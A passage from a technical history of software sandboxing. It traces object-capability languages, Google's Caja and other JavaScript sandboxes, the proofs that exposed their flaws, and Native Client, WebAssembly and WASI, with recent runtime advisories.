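The most common practical complaint is that programmers have to pass capabilities through so much code. If a function deep inside a program needs to write to a log, every function in the chain of calls leading to it must pass the log along. In ordinary Java, the function would just open the file. Mettler and colleagues reply that many Java programmers already pass resources this way to make their programs easier to test, a practice known as dependency injection. Endowment also helps, because an object can receive the log from its creator and keep it for later calls. Passing the extra parameters is still work, but it lets a reviewer see which parts of the program can write to the log.

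Finding out who can read a particular file is harder. In a system with permission lists, an administrator can look at the file's list. In E, a guest may have access through a forwarder that belongs to another object, and a list of direct references to the file will not include that guest. Miller replies that permission lists also miss indirect access. On Unix, a program that can read a file can pass its contents to a program that can't, and the file's permissions won't show this.

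Drossopoulou and Noble make a related criticism in *The Need for Capability Policies* (2013), that programs using capabilities tend to show the low-level mechanism rather than the policy it is meant to enforce. In the contract task, the rule that the guest may read contracts and write one summary is not written on any line. A reader has to infer it from `readOnly`, `appendOnly` and everything they call.

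Capabilities also conflict with some habits and tools. Arcane Sentiment's *Object capabilities overload references* (2013) praises their elegance but objects that they tend to be incompatible with reflection. Debuggers need to look inside objects, which a capability language must prevent guests from doing. Newcomers also had few places to learn about capabilities. In Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017), the author recalls a colleague lamenting that there was still no good basic introduction. Most explanations were very long, very old or tied to one programming language.

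The remaining objection is that a capability controls who can read a contract but not where its text goes afterwards. Boebert's rule shows that capabilities can control this when each program as a whole belongs to a fixed level. A guest that reads contracts would then have no reference that let it write to anything less secret. But a guest that must also look up company addresses online needs such a reference, and nothing in E distinguishes a query containing a company's name from one containing a whole contract. The host could give the guest a wrapper that accepts only a company name, but the guest could still disguise other text as names. Mettler and colleagues accept this limit. They consider information-flow control more suitable for policies about where data travels, and capability languages more suitable for policies about side effects.

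### Small languages, widespread ideas

Neither language attracted many users. PLDB ranks E 446th among the programming languages it covers and counts 354 code repositories for E. Joe-E's code moved to GitHub through an automatic export from Google's now-closed code hosting service, and its GitHub page lists no releases.

Mettler and colleagues had predicted that programmers would be reluctant to switch to new languages, because they have years of experience and large amounts of code in the ones they already use. Programmers are also wary of extended versions of a familiar language, which may lose support. Joe-E avoided both problems by being plain Java, yet it did not become popular either. Its users kept Java's syntax and tools but lost most of its libraries, which are many programmers' main reason to choose Java. Langley (2005), in *A Practical UNIX Capability System*, similarly found earlier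 capability systems excellent but with "too high a barrier to entry".

Promises spread far more easily than the removal of ambient authority, because a JavaScript programmer can use a promise in one function without changing the rest of the program. In the mailing-list thread *Opinions sought*, Kris Kowal, who worked on promises for JavaScript, recalls studying Miller's and Close's work on Q, Waterken's promise library, and thinks this was timely for the arrival of promises in the language. Programmers can't remove ambient authority gradually within a single guest, because one library that can still open any file by name undoes the protection. A host can accept only plug-ins written in Joe-E while the rest of the program stays in Java, but then plug-in developers have to do without ordinary libraries.

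The full model was therefore most practical for people who controlled a whole platform. *Objects as Secure Capabilities* (Duffy, 2015) describes Midori, an experimental Microsoft operating system with no ambient authority. Each program declared what it needed, and the system passed the corresponding objects to its main function at startup. Web companies had similar control over the code they accepted. Caja, which Miller, Samuel and colleagues (2008) designed at Google, applied the same rules to JavaScript in web pages. In 2013 Drossopoulou and Noble called the object-capability model one of the industry standards for the security of web-based software.

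More recent systems often pass capabilities between separate programs, so that each can keep its own language and libraries. *awesome ocap*, a community list of capability projects, includes Cloudflare's service for running customers' code and Cap'n Web, a 2025 system for calls between browsers and servers. In the mailing-list thread *Comparing capability systems* (2026), Alan Karp sorts current systems by whether they use object references, opaque tokens or certificates, and only those that use object references need a language like E.

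## Caja and the attempt to make JavaScript safe, 2007 to 2026

Google's Caja project (Spanish for "box") applied Joe-E's approach to JavaScript, which every browser already ran. It was meant to keep much more existing code working than Joe-E did. Ben Laurie announced it in November 2007, writing that Google would leave the language as it was and "restrict it to a large subset" (quoted in Financial Cryptography, 2007).

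By then, web pages combined code from unrelated parties. A newspaper's page carried advertisements from several networks, and a personal home page such as iGoogle carried gadgets that showed the weather or the user's bank balance. This JavaScript ran with the same rights as the page's own code, so an advertisement could read passwords as the user typed them. Politz, Guha and Krishnamurthi (2014), in *Typed-Based Verification of Web Sandboxes*, describe an advertisement that took over the New York Times website and urged visitors to buy fake anti-virus software. The newspaper may have had good reason to trust its advertising network, but such networks accepted JavaScript from anyone with a credit card.

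A site could put a stranger's code in a frame, a nested page that the browser keeps apart from the page around it, but publishers often chose not to. Maffeis and Taly point out in *Language-Based Isolation of Untrusted JavaScript* that a frame confines an advertisement to one rectangle, and advertisements that float over the rest of the page earned more. Facebook wanted its users' applications to be part of their profiles. Yahoo wanted to run outside developers' applications directly on its pages, but according to *Some Thoughts Regarding Caja* (2008), it could not spare engineers to review possibly thousands of applications.

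Webmail services and blogs instead deleted every script from the content they displayed. Miller, Samuel and colleagues (2008) complained in *Caja* that existing filters "disinfect the patient but leave a corpse". Fifteen years after Borenstein's active mail, e-mail still could not safely carry a program.

### How Caja rewrote a guest

Developers wrote Caja guest code in more or less ordinary JavaScript. A translator called the cajoler checked and rewrote it before it reached a browser.

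In an ordinary page, a script can use any name that the page defines. One such name is `window`, an object that leads to everything the browser offers, including the network, stored data and the user's location. Programmers call a name that a program uses without defining it a free variable. The cajoler wrapped the guest in a function and turned each free variable into a lookup on an object supplied by the host, called `IMPORTS___`. For the contract task, one line would change roughly like this:

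```
contracts.read("acme.txt")          // what the guest's author writes

___.callPub(                        // what the browser runs
    ___.readPub(IMPORTS___, "contracts"),
    "read", ["acme.txt"])
```

The identifier `___` refers to Caja's run-time library. `readPub` looks for `contracts` among the imports, and `callPub` calls its `read` method if the method is public. Both `___` and `IMPORTS___` are parameters of the function that wraps the guest code, so the finished code has no free variables. If the host has not supplied `contracts`, the lookup finds nothing and the call fails, and the same applies to `window`.

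The cajoler rejected some programs outright. It refused any name ending in two underscores, which kept guests from reaching Caja's internals and some dangerous properties that browsers had added. It refused the `with` statement, which makes it unclear what a name refers to. It also restricted the keyword `this`. Inside a method, `this` means the method's object, but in a function called on its own it meant `window`, so a looser rule would have given guests access to the whole page.

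Caja had to make other checks while the guest code ran. JavaScript lets a program compute the name of a property, as in `obj[name]`, and inspecting the source cannot determine what `name` will contain. The cajoler therefore replaced each such access with a call to the library, which checked the computed name. Caja also froze the objects that all JavaScript code shares, such as the one from which every array inherits its methods. Otherwise, one guest could have used them to pass messages to another or to change how the other's arrays worked.

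The last part of Caja was a set of wrappers around the page's objects. A browser represents each paragraph or button as an object, and each object links to the document, which links to `window`. A guest given a single unwrapped paragraph could therefore reach everything dangerous, violating the condition R(S) ∩ D = ∅ from the discussion of Python. Caja instead gave guests wrappers that offered safe operations and returned only other wrappers. Miller and colleagues compare the rewritten guest to a program running in a processor's restricted mode, and the wrappers to device drivers. They warn that Caja protects a wrapper's internals from the guest, but that someone still has to write the wrapper correctly in full JavaScript.

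Caja set no limits on computation, and it let guest programs draw random numbers and read the clock, although both can serve as covert channels. Its specification allows the clock on the grounds that a guest can only read it. The designers wanted a rewritten program either to behave as it would in plain JavaScript or to stop with an error, and they listed the few cases where it did neither. They meant full Caja for porting old code and recommended that new code use Cajita ("little box"), a smaller subset without `this` that was easier to analyse.

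### Facebook's FBJS and Crockford's ADsafe

Facebook's version, FBJS, also rewrote guest code. It gave each application's top-level names a prefix unique to that application, so `document` became something like `a12345_document`. Facebook supplied an object with that name that passed acceptable requests to the real document. FBJS also wrapped each use of `this` in a checking function that returned nothing if `this` was `window`.

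ADsafe, which Douglas Crockford designed for advertisements on Yahoo and elsewhere, did not rewrite anything. A checker accepted or rejected the advertisement as it stood, and the advertiser had to write the calls to ADsafe's library by hand. ADsafe banned `this` altogether. The difference shows in what each system required in place of `obj[name]`, as Politz and colleagues list it (the Caja form comes from a later version than the example above):

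| Sandbox | Replacement for `obj[name]` | Who inserts it |
|---|---|---|
| ADsafe | `ADSAFE.get(obj, name)` | The guest's author |
| FBJS | `a12345_obj[$FBJS.idx(name)]` | Facebook's translator |
| Caja | `$v.r($v.ro('obj'), $v.ro('name'))` | The cajoler |

Desmet and Nikiforakis describe a practical drawback of each approach in *Sandboxing Javascript*. Existing scripts do not run in a strict subset like ADsafe. A translator like Caja's rewrites scripts on an intermediate server, so the browser can no longer fetch them directly from their authors. Yahoo nevertheless chose Caja for its application platform, where developers would bring their own code and habits.

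### What the proofs found

Academics studied FBJS and ADsafe because their central promise, that guests could not reach `window`, was simple enough to try to prove. Maffeis and Taly had helped write a mathematical description of the JavaScript standard. It is about 60 pages long and defines what each kind of statement does to a program's memory. When they used it to attempt the proof, they found that guests could reach `window`.

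Two functions in FBJS's library returned `window` when a guest called them in an unexpected way. A subtler flaw let a guest replace the checking functions, because JavaScript sometimes stores a program's variables in an object the program can access. Facebook repaired these flaws within 24 hours. The subtler flaw affected browsers differently, depending on how closely each followed the standard. Internet Explorer 7 was immune only because it departed from the standard in both relevant places, so even a correct proof about standard JavaScript would not have held for some browsers.

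ADsafe's weakness came from the pages that hosted the advertisements. Many pages load libraries that add functions to JavaScript's shared objects, and one very common library added a way to run any text as code. An advertisement that passed ADsafe's checker could use it. Crockford responded by setting conditions for the host pages, but Maffeis and Taly found these less precise than the rules for the advertisements.

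Protecting the page also does not protect guests from each other. In *Object Capabilities and Isolation of Untrusted Web Applications*, Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly found that two Facebook applications could exchange data through a built-in function that both could modify, and that a hostile one could use the same weakness to take over the page. Caja's frozen objects prevent this. The three also proved that a subset of JavaScript based on Cajita obeys the object-capability rules, and that guests with no overlapping capabilities therefore cannot interfere with each other. The proof confirmed that Caja's central idea was sound, but it covered only a model of the small language and left out the translation from the larger one, the run-time library and the page wrappers.

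Politz, Eliopoulos and colleagues (2015), in *ADsafety*, verified the library that ADsafe actually used, about 1,800 lines of JavaScript. They defined a type called Widget that covers every value a guest may hold. It includes numbers, text and objects without forbidden properties, and excludes unwrapped page elements. Every library function that a guest can call must accept any Widget values and return a Widget. If the library passes this test, the guest's program p can never leave the type, however many steps it takes:

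if p : Widget and p → p′, then p′ : Widget

The guest never obtains an element of the page, because an element is not a Widget. The type checker took 20 seconds to check the library, so rerunning it after each change was practical.

Crockford had given the researchers four properties that ADsafe was meant to guarantee. The flaws they found included a checker that overlooked forbidden names in quotation marks. Many library functions also assumed that a guest would pass them text, but a guest could pass an object that changed between the check and the use. Crockford had offered a plate of shrimp for a malicious program that passed the checker, and he agreed that the researchers had won it. After he fixed the flaws, they proved two of the properties, that guests cannot load new code and that they cannot get direct references to page elements. The third, that a guest can change only its own part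 of the page, depended partly on checks of the page's HTML that their method did not cover. The fourth, that two guests on a page cannot communicate, was false, and Crockford withdrew it.

*Automated Analysis of Security-Critical JavaScript APIs* describes an automatic tool that found a flaw in ADsafe and verified the repaired version. Politz and colleagues report that their type checker catches the same flaw. ADsafe received all this scrutiny even though it was small enough to read in a day or two. Caja was far larger, and the outside reviewers Google commissioned called it "hard to review" because no document listed the rules its code had to maintain or where the code enforced them. By 2014 Caja's developers had disclosed at least a dozen flaws that broke the sandbox. Politz and colleagues called web sandboxes of this kind "a brittle technology" because a single missing check could undo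 all the others.

### Apps Script moves to frames

Caja's best-known use within Google was in Apps Script, which lets people write programs that add their own panels and dialogs to Google's documents and spreadsheets. (Another candidate was Google Wave, a tool for shared documents. According to *Google Caja*, the team gave a triumphant demonstration there, and Google cancelled Wave two days later.)

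Apps Script at first offered two sandboxes built on Caja, one of them for older browsers. In December 2014 Google added a third option, which put the guest's page in a frame. Ten months later, Gupta (2015) announced in *Google Apps Script* that Google would drop both Caja modes. The frame made user interfaces faster, gave developers a choice of JavaScript libraries and supported more features, such as file uploads. Google's *Enum SandboxMode* says that the frame "imposes many fewer restrictions" and that all scripts had moved to it by July 2016.

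Frames had also improved since Caja began. HTML5, a revision of the web's page format, let a host switch off particular powers of a frame, such as opening new windows. Google served guests' pages from a separate domain, so the browser's ordinary rules kept them from accessing the user's document. The browser's developers maintained this barrier, and guests could use the real page objects of their own frames, so nobody had to write and update wrappers.

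Most scripts needed no changes. Google's *Migrating to IFRAME Sandbox Mode* lists the small changes that others needed. For example, developers had to load outside resources over encrypted connections and specify where links should open. Caja had kept forms from submitting, but in the new mode they submitted unless the developer prevented it. Google accepted that the new mode would not run in Internet Explorer 9.

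A frame puts weaker limits on what guest code can do than Caja did. By default, scripts in a frame can contact servers, so a guest that receives the contracts could upload them unless the host adds restrictions. With Caja, the host could leave the network out of `IMPORTS___`. Apps Script developers were mostly writing panels for their own documents, and the libraries and speed evidently mattered more to them than tighter limits.

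### Archived in January 2021

In 2008, Miller and colleagues listed "uncontrolled language growth" among the hazards of building on JavaScript. Browser makers could add a dangerous feature at any time, and the designers of a safe subset would have to exclude it without knowing that it existed. This happened in 2017, when browsers gained new kinds of function and a new way to import code, both of which let a program run text as code. By then Caja included SES (Secure ECMAScript, after the standard's name for JavaScript), a newer version that relied on protections in the browser and did not always rewrite the guest code. SES did not account for the new features, so it let them through. Reid (2017), in *Caja Security Advisory 2017-11-14*, called the result "a complete breach of the Caja sandbox".

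Caja's developers went back to parsing and rewriting every guest program, allowing only language features they understood. This in effect returned Caja from a blocklist to an allowlist. It also made debugging harder for people writing guest programs, because error messages no longer pointed to the right line of their code.

Another complete breach came from the page itself. When a guest's HTML contained a forbidden element, Caja renamed the element to make it harmless. But browsers read the contents of some elements as plain text and those of others as HTML, depending on the element's name, so renaming could turn text that Caja had not checked into live HTML (Reid, 2019, *Caja Security Advisory 2019-06-06*). Guests without access to a page were unaffected. The proofs about JavaScript subsets could not have revealed this flaw, because it came from HTML.

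Google archived Caja on January 31, 2021, and stopped fixing even its security flaws. Its archive notice says that Caja had not been developed to keep up with research on web security, and that Google's engineers and outsiders had reported several vulnerabilities as a result. Google recommended another of its libraries, Closure, to people who used Caja to clean up HTML, but the notice included no replacement for running untrusted scripts.

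The order of events suggests that the flaws were not the main cause of Caja's end. Apps Script stopped using Caja more than a year before the 2017 breach, and Google cited speed and features as its reasons. After Caja lost its largest known user, there was less reason to maintain it, while browsers kept changing. Java's Security Manager ended in much the same way, because it needed constant work from experts and protected few people.

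### What JavaScript kept

Some of Caja's rules became part of JavaScript. ECMAScript 5, the 2009 version of the standard, introduced `Object.freeze`, which lets any program freeze an object. It also introduced strict mode, in which `this` no longer means `window` in a function called on its own. Caja had needed its translator for both. *Google Caja* credits `Object.freeze` to Miller's advocacy on the standards committee. Agoric (2018), the company where Miller continued this work, says its founders also championed promises and proxies. These are participants' accounts of their own influence, but *Automated Analysis of Security-Critical JavaScript APIs* mentions a restricted version of JavaScript that the committee devised for isolation.

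With these features, SES could become an ordinary library. Its developers now also call it Hardened JavaScript. The host first freezes all of JavaScript's built-in objects, then creates a compartment for each guest with its own global names. A new compartment cannot access the network or the page, and the host adds what the guest needs, as in E.

Host and guest still share the same built-in objects, so they can pass arrays and functions to each other directly. This is harder between frames, because each frame has its own copy of those objects. For example, JavaScript's usual test for an array gives the wrong answer for an array from another frame. But SES freezes the built-in objects, which breaks libraries that add methods to them.

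In *SES*, Miller (2019) presents the library mainly as protection against a program's own components. An update to a harmless package can add code that steals data, as happened with event-stream, a popular JavaScript package. MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet that runs in the browser, uses SES with the tool LavaMoat to limit what each package in the wallet can reach. Agoric uses SES to confine smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, and Moddable uses it for programs on small devices.

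MetaMask also runs plug-ins from outside developers. A hostile plug-in that obtained a user's keys could empty the wallet, so MetaMask does not rely on SES alone. OtterSec's *MetaMask Snaps* describes three layers, with SES innermost, LavaMoat around it and an isolated frame outside.

Agoric and MetaMask both rely on SES to confine outside code, according to the library's page on Socket, a site that monitors software packages. The library has had serious flaws. OSV's *CVE-2025-32792* (2025) records that some variables declared by the surrounding page were visible inside compartments until version 1.12.0. Hardened JavaScript's website also lists limits that no update will remove. A frozen object can still have private data that its methods change, so two guests that share one may be able to communicate through it. The library also does not protect a program's availability, so a guest stuck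 in an endless loop can stop its host from running. Compartments are not yet part of JavaScript. Endo, the project that maintains SES, describes Hardened JavaScript as a proposal before the standards committee.

### Figma changes its mind

The design software company Figma compared a language sandbox with a separate interpreter in 2019, when it opened its product to plug-ins. It first chose the Realms shim, a library related to SES that ran plug-ins in the browser's own JavaScript engine with a separate set of global objects. Someone then privately reported a vulnerability in the library. Figma deployed a fix the following week, checked the published plug-ins and found no sign that any had exploited the flaw.

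Figma then dropped the Realms shim anyway. Its *an update on plugin security* explains that plug-ins now run in QuickJS, a JavaScript interpreter written in C, which Figma compiled to WebAssembly. Figma had considered this design from the start, according to a note it later added to *How to build a plugin system on the web*.

In the first design, Figma's objects and the plug-in's objects were in the same engine, and one overlooked link between them could let a plug-in escape the sandbox. In the second, the plug-in runs inside a block of memory that belongs to QuickJS and contains no browser objects. Figma adds a few functions through which the plug-in can request changes to a drawing. This is close to Safe-Tcl's pair of interpreters. An interpreter inside WebAssembly runs more slowly than the browser's engine, and every value passed between the two has to be copied or translated. But plug-ins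 are still written in JavaScript, and the design removes the cause of Caja's 2017 breach, because a new browser feature is not available inside QuickJS until someone adds it.

### Compatibility, safety and expressivity

Caja was one of many attempts to add capabilities to an existing language. In *Tradeoffs in Retrofitting Security*, Miller (2007) compared projects for seven languages and found that they balanced legacy compatibility (how much old code still runs), safety (how well the sandbox contains guest code) and expressivity (how much guest code can do) differently.

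ADsafe gave up compatibility with existing code, so guest programs had to be written for it. In return, its library stayed small enough for researchers to verify, although they could prove only two of its four promised properties. FBJS and Caja tried to keep old code working, which caused much of their difficulty. Caja's specification refers to the "Rube-Goldbergian complexity" of `this`, a keyword that Cajita omitted and Caja supported only for existing programs. SES was later designed for less compatibility than Caja, and its task was easier because JavaScript had changed in the meantime.

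Frames and separate interpreters keep compatibility and are easier to secure, but they reduce expressivity. Host and guest must exchange messages instead of sharing live objects, and an advertisement cannot move around the page. These limits hardly matter for a panel beside a spreadsheet, but they matter a good deal for MetaMask, whose wallet consists of hundreds of packages that call one another constantly and could not each run in a frame.

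## From Native Client to WebAssembly, 1993 to 2026

Figma's plug-ins run inside a block of memory that they cannot leave. This way of confining a program dates from 1993. It works on machine code, so programmers can write in C, Pascal or any other language with a suitable compiler.

The inventors had plug-ins in mind too. *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues, 1993) describes the database POSTGRES, which let users add data types such as polygons by loading their own C code into it. A bug in that code could corrupt the whole database. Extensions caused similar trouble in the desktop publishing program Quark Xpress, whose users blamed Quark for other companies' bugs. The operating system could have isolated each extension in its own process, but even a well-optimised call between processes took a hundred to a thousand times as long as an ordinary call, and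 one query in their tests called the users' code more than 1.4 million times.

### Forcing every address into range

Wahbe and colleagues named their method software fault isolation. It keeps the guest in the host's process but changes the guest's machine code so that it can write only to one region of memory and jump only to code in another. All addresses in a region begin with the same digits.

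Suppose the guest's data region runs from 2A000000 to 2AFFFFFF. (These are hexadecimal numbers, which use the letters A to F as extra digits.) If the compiler cannot tell in advance where a write will go, it adds two instructions before it:

| Step | Address |
|---|---|
| The guest tries to write to | 7F001234 |
| AND with 00FFFFFF clears the first two digits | 00001234 |
| OR with 2A000000 replaces them | 2A001234 |

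Masking leaves an address unchanged if it is already in the region and changes any other address to one inside it, so the guest can damage its own data but not the host's. It saves time because it doesn't check whether the address was legitimate. Masking takes two instructions, while a version that detects and reports bad addresses takes four.

A hostile guest might skip the masking by jumping straight to the write. The compiler therefore reserves a register (a storage slot in the processor) that only the added instructions may change. Every write takes its address from this register, which holds a valid address even if the guest skips the masking. When the host loads the guest, a verifier checks that the code follows these rules, so the host doesn't have to trust the compiler.

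The guest also cannot call the operating system directly. Its requests go to trusted code in the host, which works much like Safe-Tcl's aliases. The host can use a timer to stop a call that never ends.

Masking slowed programs by about 4% on average. In return, a call into the guest and back took 1.1 microseconds on one test machine, compared with 0.1 for an ordinary call and 205 for a message between processes. Wahbe and colleagues express the trade-off as a formula:

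saving = (1 − r)·t_c − h·t_d

Here t_c is the share of time the program spends on calls between host and guest, t_d is the share it spends in guest code, h is the slowdown from masking, and r is the time a call takes relative to the operating system's method. With h at 4.3%, a program that spends 10% of its time on these calls and the rest in guest code runs faster overall if the calls take at least 39% less time.

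The 4% slowdown comes from masking only writes and jumps. A guest could still read all of the host's memory, which hardly matters if the guest is a buggy polygon library but is a serious problem if it might steal contracts. Masking reads as well raised the slowdown to about 22% on one machine and about 18% on the other. *Omniware*, by Lucco, Sharp and Wahbe, describes a later system that used the method to run portable programs from the web.

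### Native Client

Google brought software fault isolation to the browser with Native Client. Yee, Sehr and colleagues (2009) designed it for work that JavaScript was then too slow to do, such as physics simulation.

Most personal computers used x86 processors, whose instructions vary in length. If a program jumps into the middle of an instruction, the processor interprets the bytes from that point as different instructions, which a checker reading from the beginning would miss. The computer scientist Greg Morrisett told The Register in 2011 that checking every possible reading was infeasible, and that the trick was to force the instructions into alignment.

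Native Client divides the guest's code into blocks of 32 bytes, and no instruction may cross from one block into the next. Before a jump to a computed address, a mask rounds the address down to a multiple of 32, so a jump to address 1,003 lands on 992. Yee and colleagues prove that a guest can then execute only instructions that the checker has examined. From any examined instruction, the guest can continue in three ways:

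- It can go on to the next instruction, which the checker has also examined.
- It can jump to a fixed address, which the checker has looked up.
- It can jump to a masked address, which is the start of a block and therefore the start of an examined instruction.

Native Client confined data access with a feature of x86 processors that limits a program to one range of addresses. This covered reads as well as writes and needed no masks.

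The checker was fewer than 600 C statements long and could process about 30 megabytes of code per second. Programs in a standard benchmark set ran about 5% slower on average and 12% slower at worst, although padding made a few more than 50% larger.

Programmers could easily move existing code to Native Client. An 11,000-line video decoder needed about twenty more lines, and a physics library took a couple of hours to port. The limits on the code's effects were much stricter. Native Client rejected instructions that call the operating system, offered no access to local files by name and omitted the functions for opening network connections. A guest program could reach the network only through the page's JavaScript, under the browser's usual rules. For the contract task, the user would first have had to install a trusted plug-in that could read the folder.

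Native Client's designers believed this sandbox was robust but added a second one, which intercepted calls to the operating system, as an extra layer of defence. Random tests exposed critical errors in early versions of the checker, and a public contest in 2009 found more bugs. Two years later Morrisett called the system "pretty robust".

### Why one company's design lost

A Native Client program contained x86 code, so it could not run on other kinds of processor. In 2013 Google introduced Portable Native Client (PNaCl), which let developers distribute intermediate code that Chrome translated for the user's machine. Other browsers still did not run PNaCl programs.

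In *WebAssembly*, O'Callahan (2017) recalls explaining to Google, as a Mozilla engineer, why Mozilla would not adopt PNaCl. PNaCl code was cut off from the page's JavaScript, so Google had created Pepper, a set of functions that let the code draw, play sound and so on. Pepper duplicated functions that browsers already had, and neither it nor PNaCl's code format had a proper specification. A rival browser maker would therefore have had to reproduce Chrome's behaviour, bugs included, or import a large amount of Google's code and keep up with Google's changes.

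Mozilla responded with asm.js, a subset of JavaScript. A compiler translated C programs into statements like this one:

```
HEAP32[address >> 2] = (x + 1) | 0;
```

`HEAP32` is a JavaScript array that serves as the program's memory. The `| 0` keeps the result a 32-bit integer, so the browser can translate the statement into fast machine arithmetic. The guest cannot write outside the array, because JavaScript has no way to do that. Browsers already ran JavaScript, so asm.js needed almost no new specification. It used the page's existing functions for everything else.

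O'Callahan, whose essay is subtitled "Mozilla Won", is hardly neutral, but Google's explanation is compatible with his. *Goodbye PNaCl, Hello WebAssembly!* (Nelson, 2017) announced that Google would remove PNaCl from ordinary web pages in early 2018. Nelson, who worked on PNaCl at Google, wrote that it had worked well in Chrome but not across all browsers, and that few people used it.

PNaCl's sandbox was in one respect stronger than what replaced it, and PNaCl did not lose because of weak sandboxing. Native Client checked the finished machine code, so a compiler error alone could not allow a program to escape the sandbox. With asm.js and WebAssembly, as O'Callahan acknowledges, the browser's compiler is part of the trusted base.

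### WebAssembly's rules

Engineers from all the major browser makers designed WebAssembly together. Rossberg, Titzer and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Bringing the Web Up to Speed with WebAssembly* as a compact binary code that compilers for other languages can produce. Like asm.js, it uses a block of memory and calls the page's existing functions, but it has its own instructions.

These instructions work on a stack of values. To add 3 and 4, a program puts both on the stack, and the addition replaces them with 7:

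```
i32.const 3
i32.const 4
i32.add
```

Each instruction has a type that specifies what it takes from the stack and what it puts back. Before running a guest, the browser makes one pass through its code to work out the types of the values on the stack at every point. It rejects the guest if the stack would hold too few values, or values of the wrong type, for any instruction. Java's verifier did similar work on a language of classes and objects, whereas the first version of WebAssembly had only four types, all numeric.

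WebAssembly has no instruction for jumping to an arbitrary address. A branch can only exit a block that encloses it or go back to the start of an enclosing loop. A guest therefore can't jump into the middle of an instruction, so WebAssembly doesn't need Native Client's padding. Return addresses are stored outside the guest's memory, so the guest can't change where a function returns. A guest can choose which function to call at run time, but only by the function's position in a table, and the call fails if the function has the wrong type.

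The guest's data is in linear memory, an array of bytes that grows in pages of 65,536 bytes. An access of n bytes at address a, in a memory of m bytes, must satisfy

a + n ≤ m

In a memory of one page, a guest can read four bytes at address 65,532 but not at 65,534, because the last two would be outside. The second read causes a trap, an error that stops the guest's computation at once. On many machines this check adds almost no running time, because the runtime (the program that runs the guest) leaves the addresses after the memory unused and the processor detects the overrun. Wahbe and colleagues had used the same technique at the edges of their regions.

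The remaining rule is that a WebAssembly program, or module, can affect things outside itself only through functions that the host supplies. Its instructions can only calculate and use the module's own memory. The module lists the outside functions it needs, and the host must supply each one before the module can run.

The original 2017 paper gave exact mathematical definitions of all these rules in two pages. Other researchers later checked the safety proofs by computer. The definitions also gave browser makers a specification, which PNaCl had lacked, so each could write its own version.

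### The contract task as a module

In WebAssembly's text format, a very simple guest for the contract task could look like this:

```
(module
  (import "host" "read_contract"
    (func $read (param i32 i32 i32) (result i32)))
  (import "host" "write_summary"
    (func $write (param i32 i32)))
  (memory (export "memory") 1)
  (func (export "run")
    (call $write
      (i32.const 0)
      (call $read (i32.const 0) (i32.const 0) (i32.const 200)))))
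```

The two imports are the guest's only access to the outside. `read_contract` takes the number of a contract, an address in the guest's memory and a maximum length. It copies the text to that address and returns the number of bytes it copied. `write_summary` takes an address and a length. This guest writes the first 200 bytes of contract 0 as its summary, but a guest that wrote a better summary would have the same imports.

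A reviewer can read the limits of the guest's power in the first four lines after `(module`, however long the rest is. Joe-E gave reviewers something similar, but only for programs that passed its checker. Here the guest's author can write in C and use existing C libraries that need only these two functions from outside.

Developers must still write the host's functions carefully, because the guest passes an address as a plain number. `read_contract` must check that the text will fit inside the guest's memory before copying it there. stack.watch's *Bytecodealliance*, a list of published flaws, includes a mistake of this kind in WAMR, a small WebAssembly runtime. One WAMR function checked that there was room for one result but could then write several, past the end of the guest's memory. The developers fixed it in 2026.

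### Files and networks as imports

If every host invented its own `read_contract`, developers would have to adapt their programs to each host. WASI, the standard interface, defines common functions for things such as files, clocks and network connections, and each host decides which of them to supply. For files, the host opens a folder in advance and gives the guest a handle to it, and the guest can open only what is inside that folder. The handle is a number, like a Unix file descriptor, and it works as a capability because the guest gains no access by guessing numbers.

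The component model, a newer standard, lets modules exchange text, lists and handles as well as numbers. A component is a module with a typed description of everything it imports and exports. In simplified form, the one for the contract task might be:

```
interface contracts {
  names: func() -> list<string>;
  read: func(name: string) -> string;
}
interface summary {
  append: func(text: string);
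}
world summariser {
  import contracts;
  import summary;
  export run: func();
}
```

The runtime now copies the text between host and guest, so whoever writes `read` no longer has to check addresses. Components can also import from each other. Each normally has its own memory, so a program could put a library it does not fully trust in a separate component with fewer rights. *The XZ Backdoor and Wasmtime*, published by the Bytecode Alliance, the organisation behind the Wasmtime runtime, presents this as a defence against backdoors in the libraries that programs depend on. MetaMask wanted the same protection from SES, which handles only JavaScript, but components can be written in different languages.

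The convenience enlarges the trusted base, because somebody has to write all these functions correctly. RustSec's *Filesystem sandbox escape when paths or symlinks contain trailing slashes* (2026) records a Wasmtime flaw rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity. On some operating systems, a guest that could write to one permitted folder could reach any file available to the host. WebAssembly's own rules held, but the code that interprets file paths mishandled trailing slashes. Red Hat's *Access control bypass allows unauthorized file truncation via specific open flags* (2026) describes another flaw, which let a guest truncate a file without permission by opening it with certain options. Anyone writing a Safe-Tcl alias for reading one folder had to get the same details right.

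Like E, WASI also does not control where a contract's text goes once a guest with network access has read it.

### What the sandbox leaves unprotected

Rossberg and colleagues write that a buggy or malicious module can at worst "make a mess of the data in its own memory". This limit protects the host, but the guest's users may care about that data. C programs often contain bugs that write past the end of an array. Such a bug can still overwrite whatever the compiler put next to the array when the program is compiled to WebAssembly, as long as the write stays inside linear memory. It can even overwrite constants stored there, which an operating system could mark as read-only in a native program, because all of WebAssembly's ordinary linear memory is writable.

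Suppose the summariser uses an old C library to read contracts, and one contract triggers a bug of this kind. Whoever wrote the contract might then control what the guest does. The guest still has only two imports, so the most harm it can do is return a false summary. If it could also send e-mail, the bug might change the recipient's address, making the guest a confused deputy even though the sandbox is intact.

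Speculative execution causes a different problem. When a guest reads from memory, the processor may predict that the address will pass the bounds check and fetch the data early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result, but the fetch has already changed the contents of its cache, a small, fast memory. By timing later reads, a guest may be able to recover the discarded value. Researchers disclosed attacks of this type, called Spectre, in January 2018. They weaken Rossberg and colleagues' conclusion that untrusted modules can safely share an address space with other code, since a guest can obey every rule of WebAssembly and still extract information about data outside its memory.

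Runtimes can reduce the risk by computing addresses so that even a wrong guess by the processor leads to a harmless address. This resembles the masks of 1993, which had no yes-or-no check whose result the processor could guess. Browser makers also began to put different websites in separate processes and made clocks less precise. WebAssembly has no instruction for reading a clock, so a host can make timing harder by not providing one, though a guest may find other ways to measure time.

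WebAssembly also places no limits on computation, so a guest can loop forever. Wasmtime lets the host give a guest a budget, called fuel, which the guest's instructions use up. This works only if Wasmtime counts the fuel correctly. stack.watch lists a 2026 flaw in which some kinds of call reset the count, so a guest could run far longer than its budget allowed.

### The April 2026 advisories

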